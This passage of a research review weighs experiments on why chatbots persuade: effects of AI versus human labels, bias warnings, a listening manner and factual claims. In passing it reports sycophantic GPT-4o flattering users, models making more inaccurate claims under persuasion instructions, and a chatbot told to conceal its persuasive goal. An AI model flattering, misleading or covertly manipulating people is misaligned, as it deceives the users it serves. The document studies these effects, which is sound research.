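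Reviews of older experiments show no general advantage for machines either. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI communicators were as persuasive as humans overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The AI communicators included virtual assistants and robot journalists, and all the experiments predate the models discussed here. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang) pooled 30 experiments on automated journalism and found that readers considered news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it.

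### COVID-19 theories and a better human disguise

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Paul Ballot and colleagues expected arguments to be more persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. They thought the AI label would provoke less reactance and face threat and benefit from the machine heuristic, and that these advantages would matter more for health, where people have more at stake. Only about 8% of the theories in the 2024 DebunkBot study concerned health, and the most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

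The researchers recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and kept 554 who endorsed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Two groups had three rounds of debate with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which tried to talk them out of their theory. The researchers told one group of 185 that they were talking to an AI, and the other group of 182 that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human label believable, the researchers invented backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. A control group of 187 chatted with the model about the fire service.

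Belief fell by 7.06 points even when people were told the chatbot was an AI, while it rose by 0.82 in the control group. Under the human label it fell by 12.94 points, which was 5.88 more than under the AI label (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17, d = 0.30). The results did not differ significantly among the three human roles. None of those roles implies medical expertise, so expertise is a less likely explanation for the larger drop than it would be if the chatbot had been introduced as an expert. The share of people whose belief dropped below the midpoint was also higher under the human label (18% against 12%), but not significantly.

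Afterwards, Ballot and colleagues asked about each process that was supposed to help the AI:

| Perception of the conversation | Expected under the AI label | Found under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | Lower | Higher (d = 0.26) |
| Counterarguing | Less | No significant difference (p = .06) |
| Threat to face | Lower | Higher (d = 0.24) |
| Neutrality of the partner | Higher | Lower (d = 0.52) |
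| Competition with the partner | Less | No significant difference (p = .56) |

The results for freedom and face contradict the idea that people relax when they argue with a machine. But the measure of face threat doesn't quite capture fear of judgment. Participants reported whether the replies had undermined their sense of self-worth or made them feel less unique. Someone can feel belittled by a reply without thinking that the speaker looks down on them.

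Neutrality showed the largest difference, and it was the only one of the three perceptions in the mediation analysis with a significant indirect effect. People rated the supposed human 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of neutrality went with 5.65 points less confidence in the conspiracy theory after the debate. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which Ballot and colleagues put at 3.86 points before rounding. The model divides the human label's total advantage, estimated here at 6.08 points after adjusting for initial confidence, as follows:

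$$\underbrace{3.86}_{\text{neutrality}} + \underbrace{0.75}_{\text{freedom}} - \underbrace{0.26}_{\text{face}} + \underbrace{1.73}_{\text{everything else}} = 6.08$$

Perceived neutrality accounted for nearly two thirds of the human label's advantage, and each of the other three parts could be zero. This fits the original explanation in one respect, since people who thought their partner was neutral tended to change their minds more. But the explanation also required the AI label to make the partner seem more neutral, and it had the opposite effect.

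Within the AI group, people who held the machine heuristic more strongly still rated the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their belief more (0.33). Some people do seem to see machines as objective, but too few, or too weakly, to raise the average above that of a student or a journalist. The conversation itself may have produced the heuristic. The researchers measured it after the debate, with questions that included whether people trusted AI more than humans when discussing their beliefs. Someone who had just found the chatbot convincing would be more likely to agree.

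### How far to trust the human advantage

The mediation result has the same timing problem, because people rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, partly by saying whether its position was "rooted in an objective analysis of the issue". The human label could have changed minds in some other way, and people who were persuaded could then have rated their partner as more neutral. To test whether perceived neutrality itself persuades, researchers have to change it directly, for instance by warning people that a chatbot is biased.

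The main result is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis because the labels were randomly assigned, but it is weakened by exclusions. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human after being told so, about a third of the 269 who would otherwise have been in that group. They removed nobody from the AI group for being suspicious. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, but those who remained may have been easier to convince of anything.

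A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the 87 had not changed their belief at all, the average fall for the whole human-label group would have been

$$\frac{182 \times 12.94 + 87 \times 0}{269} \approx 8.8 \text{ points},$$

only 1.7 more than under the AI label, which is too small a gap to be statistically clear. For the two groups to tie, belief would have had to rise by more than 5 points among the people removed. The exclusions could therefore account for much of the human advantage, but they are unlikely to be hiding an advantage for the AI.

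The writing style may also have made the messages less persuasive under the AI label. To keep the messages comparable, a second copy of the model rewrote every reply in a human style under both labels. The researchers instructed it to avoid compliments, argue without first acknowledging the other person's view, and make small grammatical errors. People expect chatbots to be polite and to spell correctly, so curt, careless messages may have seemed hostile or faulty from a chatbot but normal from a person. Ballot and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because Boissin and colleagues used a similar style and found that it made no difference under either label.

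They are less sure whether the AI seemed unusually biased or the humans seemed unusually fair. A student, a journalist and a trainee social worker who take part in a study have no obvious stake in the origins of COVID-19. A government official or an employee of a vaccine company might have done much worse. The experiment had no unlabelled debate as a baseline, so it can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for these particular people.

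### Why Boissin and Ballot disagree

Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for why they found a human advantage and Boissin's team did not. The first is that the studies covered different topics. Earlier research suggests that people are especially reluctant to rely on algorithms for medical matters, and people who refused a vaccine are more invested in the argument than people with a theory about Kennedy. But standard theories of persuasion predict that people who care about an issue pay more attention to the arguments and less to who is making them. Ballot and colleagues answer that people who weigh arguments carefully may also treat the source as evidence.

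Other health studies give this explanation some support. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 people in China a correction about flu vaccination in pregnancy. People were more likely to accept the corrected claim when the researchers credited it to the National Health Commission than to the chatbot DeepSeek or an unclear source. Perceived credibility (expertise and trustworthiness) mediated the difference. This comparison shows the effect of an official authority rather than of a human being. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that labelling a health correction as AI-written made it less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

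The second explanation is that the public has become warier of AI. Ballot and colleagues mention disappointing experiences with chatbots, negative news coverage and worries about manipulation and low-quality AI content. If they are right, an AI label that didn't reduce persuasion when Boissin's team ran its study could have started to do so by the time Ballot's team ran its own. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this, because they also used different models, topics and human labels. To test it, researchers would need to repeat the same design over several years.

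The two results may also be closer than they look. Boissin's article gives no interval for the label effect, so the study could have missed a human advantage of a few points. The policy-message experiment allows for a human advantage of up to 2.9 points, and the lower end of Ballot's interval is 2.6, although the two studies measured different kinds of belief. Both intervals include a small human advantage and exclude an AI advantage of 1 point or more.

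## Changing the machine's reputation, manner or facts

A label experiment brings to mind everything people associate with machines at once, from fairness to clumsiness. Researchers can instead tell everyone they are dealing with an AI and vary one suspected cause of its influence: what people have heard about it, how it treats them, or what evidence it gives. If that cause matters, removing it should make the AI less persuasive.

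### Telling people the chatbot is against them

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to undermine ChatGPT's reputation for neutrality. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each discussed one such belief they held with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without deceiving them.

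Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each participant one of four screens. One was blank. Another gave a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other two, a light and a heavy version, warned that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party the participant opposed. The heavy version also included true but unflattering facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

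Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light partisan warning and by 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning therefore cost ChatGPT

$$\frac{1.20 - 0.86}{1.20} \approx 28\%$$

of its effect (95% interval 16% to 40%), and nearly three quarters survived. Complete reversals suffered more. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4% abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavy warning. Both partisan warnings also weakened persuasion significantly more than the general warning did, so the accusation of siding with the other party had an effect beyond that of a reminder that AI can be biased.

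This is better evidence about perceived neutrality than the mediation analyses of the label experiments, because the researchers randomly assigned partisan warnings that led more Democrats and more Republicans to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The heavy warning may also have had other effects, such as making people dislike Altman.

The transcripts suggest how people resisted. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. After the heavy warning, people wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of disengaging or dismissing the arguments. This fits the idea that suspecting a speaker's motives leads people to think up counterarguments. The finding doesn't show that arguing protected their beliefs, since people who found ChatGPT unconvincing for any reason would also have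 had more to argue about.

They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions (d = −0.20). Outside an experiment, people can avoid the conversation, so a reputation for bias might reduce a chatbot's influence by more than 28%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived neutrality may be one reason why chatbots persuade, but their experiment had no human persuader, so it doesn't show that neutrality gives chatbots an advantage over people. A human economist would probably also lose influence if participants learned that she had donated to the party they opposed. If she normally lowered agreement by 1.20 points, but by only 0.86 after such a warning, neutrality would matter as much for her as for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would have no advantage. Neutrality would give the machine an advantage only if people saw it as more neutral than the human to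 begin with, and in Ballot's COVID-19 experiment they saw it as less neutral.

People can also see a chatbot as biased without seeing it as hostile to them. Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. A chatbot with that reputation would seem biased, but people might find it more convincing than usual when it told them their own side was wrong.

### Warnings that lower trust but not influence

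Other warnings have damaged AI's reputation without clearly reducing its influence. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most read a misleading article, written mainly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a warning that AI reflects human biases and can produce false information. In the second experiment, the warning added that AI can invent experts and statistics, and that people with a hidden agenda can use it to mislead.

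In both experiments, the passage lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's views. A passage praising AI had no effect on the article's influence, but it didn't raise trust either, so the result doesn't show whether a better reputation makes AI more persuasive. The article was about equally influential when the researchers credited it to a human author. Boissin and colleagues found much the same for conversations.

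*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever the user had done as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

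Both banners made the chatbot seem less objective (d = −0.11 for both) and less trustworthy. Neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A plainer banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI changed nothing the researchers measured.

These results conflict less with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison than they seem to. Spearing and colleagues had only about 100 people in each condition, so the standard error of d is about $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$, and a difference has to reach roughly 0.28 to be statistically significant. If their warning had worked as well as the heavy partisan warning, which had an effect of about 0.22, each experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. In the second experiment, the estimated reduction was 0.25 (p = .071), slightly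 larger than the effect of the partisan warning. The first experiment is better evidence that the warning failed, since a Bayesian test favoured no effect by nearly 6 to 1.

The sycophancy study was much larger, but its banners barely changed how people saw the chatbot. Perceived objectivity fell by only 0.11 standard deviations, so the chatbot's influence should fall by no more than about that much, even if it depends entirely on seeming objective. People's belief that they were in the right fell by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09. These declines were not statistically significant, but they are too close to 0.11 to show that influence doesn't depend on perceived objectivity. The results for repairing the relationship are clearer, because they were close to zero and one was in the opposite direction from a drop in influence.

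What people wanted to believe may also matter. ChatGPT argued against the participants' economic views, so a warning about its politics gave them a reason to keep those views. The sycophantic chatbot told people that they had behaved well, so acting on the warning would have meant giving up a flattering conclusion. Readers of the trickle-down article were in between. The researchers had chosen the topic because few people know it in detail or hold firm opinions on it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers may have become suspicious without knowing enough to see what was wrong with the arguments. In support of this, the warning and a later correction together reduced the article's influence more than either did alone.

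### Warnings about an intent to persuade

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a warning that did not mention political parties. The warning told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their initial position. The warning cut attitude change by an estimated 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no significant additional effect.

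The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each of 32 comparisons and then pooled the percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the warning lowered attitude change by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. That estimate is rough because the two averages may weight the comparisons differently. Some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again. If so, the warning removed more than a quarter of the persuasion.

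The chatbot became less persuasive, but general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Spearing's warning had lowered trust without clearly reducing influence. General trust in AI therefore seems a poor guide to how much a particular AI will persuade someone. People may trust AI to answer questions but still become wary when they learn that someone may have told it to change their minds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found something similar in the British experiment where a plain AI label made little difference. Some participants saw a fuller label that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion. People already knew they were talking to an AI, but they may not have known it had been told to persuade them.

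### A chatbot that listens

The non-judgment explanation concerns how safe people feel with a speaker, and a chatbot's manner can affect this even when its arguments are good. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 Americans talked to a chatbot they knew to be an AI. A control group chatted about firefighters, and the other participants discussed an issue on which they held a strong opinion, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version of the chatbot argued against them bluntly. Another argued against them while acknowledging their view, hedging its claims and asking questions. The first experiment also included a version that acknowledged people's views without the extra questions.

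People noticed the difference. In the second experiment, where the researchers asked, ratings of how well the chatbot had listened were 3.5 standard deviations higher for the listening version than for the blunt one. It also had better effects on several outcomes:

| Outcome | Advantage of listening over blunt chatbot (d) |
|---|---|
| Warmth towards people who disagree | 0.55 |
| Favourable view of their character | 0.31 |
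| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | 1.35 |
| Less extreme position on the issue | No significant difference |

Part of the difference in warmth came from the blunt chatbot making people colder towards their opponents. The listening chatbot raised warmth by only 0.23 compared with the control group. People who talked to it also became more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. But both chatbots moderated people's positions by nearly the same amount relative to the control group (0.27 for listening and 0.28 for blunt). If feeling less judged makes people change their minds, such a large difference in manner should have led to a bigger difference between these two effects.

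These results are about non-judgmental behaviour, which humans can show too. Hruschka and Appel took their techniques from research on conversations between people. The non-judgment explanation depends on people believing that the speaker is unable to think less of them, which they wouldn't believe of a human. Everyone in these experiments knew they were talking to a machine, so that belief should have been about equally common with the blunt and the listening chatbots. The chatbot's manner still made a large difference to whether people wanted to talk to it again, so they cared how it treated them even though they knew it was a machine. To separate the effects of behaviour and belief, researchers would have to present both chatbots as human to half the participants. Hruschka and Appel acknowledge that they had no such comparison.

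*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) also found that a respectful tone improved debate without changing political attitudes. A language model wrote counterarguments to the political positions of British and American participants, with varied tone and content. A respectful tone made people more open to other views and improved the quality of their replies. Using evidence instead of emotional appeals had the same benefits, and it didn't change attitudes either. A single short counterargument may be too little to change anyone's mind, even when it is respectful and backed by evidence.

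Listening seems to add little persuasion between humans too. In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who said they relied more on stories, shared values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. They also cite a field experiment in which high-quality non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

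### Taking the evidence away

A rival explanation is that chatbots persuade because they give people a lot of relevant information. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to debunk conspiracy beliefs, changing one feature at a time. The conversations still reduced those beliefs when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds or asked them to debate it, and when the AI gave concise answers or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

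Participants in that version were still talking to an AI, but whatever neutrality and inability to judge they attributed to it were apparently not enough to change their minds without evidence. The experiment doesn't rule out that these beliefs helped when evidence was present. Removing the evidence could also have lowered the chatbot's perceived neutrality, since a chatbot that argues without evidence may seem more like a salesman. If the groups were equal, each version had about 160 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

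The result for disclosed intent differs from that of Orchinik and Rand, who found that a warning about persuasion made the AI less persuasive. Their warning also said that AI might mislead, whereas Costello and colleagues told people only that its goal was to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand also point to the subject matter. The political issues they used have reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who suspects selective evidence can turn to the other side's arguments. A conspiracy theorist may find it harder to answer a specific fact about the theory.

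However, a chatbot may be able to weaken a conspiracy belief without presenting counterevidence, by getting believers to find the weaknesses themselves. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it with less conviction afterwards.

### Adding more information

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They randomly instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, changing attitudes by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. A strategy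 modelled on deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about people's experiences and listen without judgment, did worse than the simple instruction.

Strategies that led models to make more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Every persuader was an AI, so a difference between AI and human labels can't explain these results. But the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more expert or more impartial.

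The information did not have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making things up didn't seem to help in itself, since another model was no more persuasive when told to fabricate information. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to check much of it.

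The contest with expert humans helps explain why AI might have an advantage in supplying information. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits on length and speed that erased the AI's persuasive advantage also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. After Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was not statistically significant.

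The neutrality explanation could still account for part of this result. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, but a 294-word reply in under a second is a strong hint. The slower AI seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, so it might have been less persuasive because people no longer took it for a machine. Two findings make this less likely. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, which the neutrality of machines cannot explain. People also rated the slower AI about 11.8 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, nearly twice the drop in how understood they felt.

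Long, rapid replies might also persuade people by leaving them less time to think of objections. People would then counterargue less, as the neutrality explanation predicts, even if nobody believed the machine was neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to fade faster, so they checked whether the AI's effects had faded more than those of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did, so the result doesn't support the idea that it succeeded mainly by giving people less time to object.
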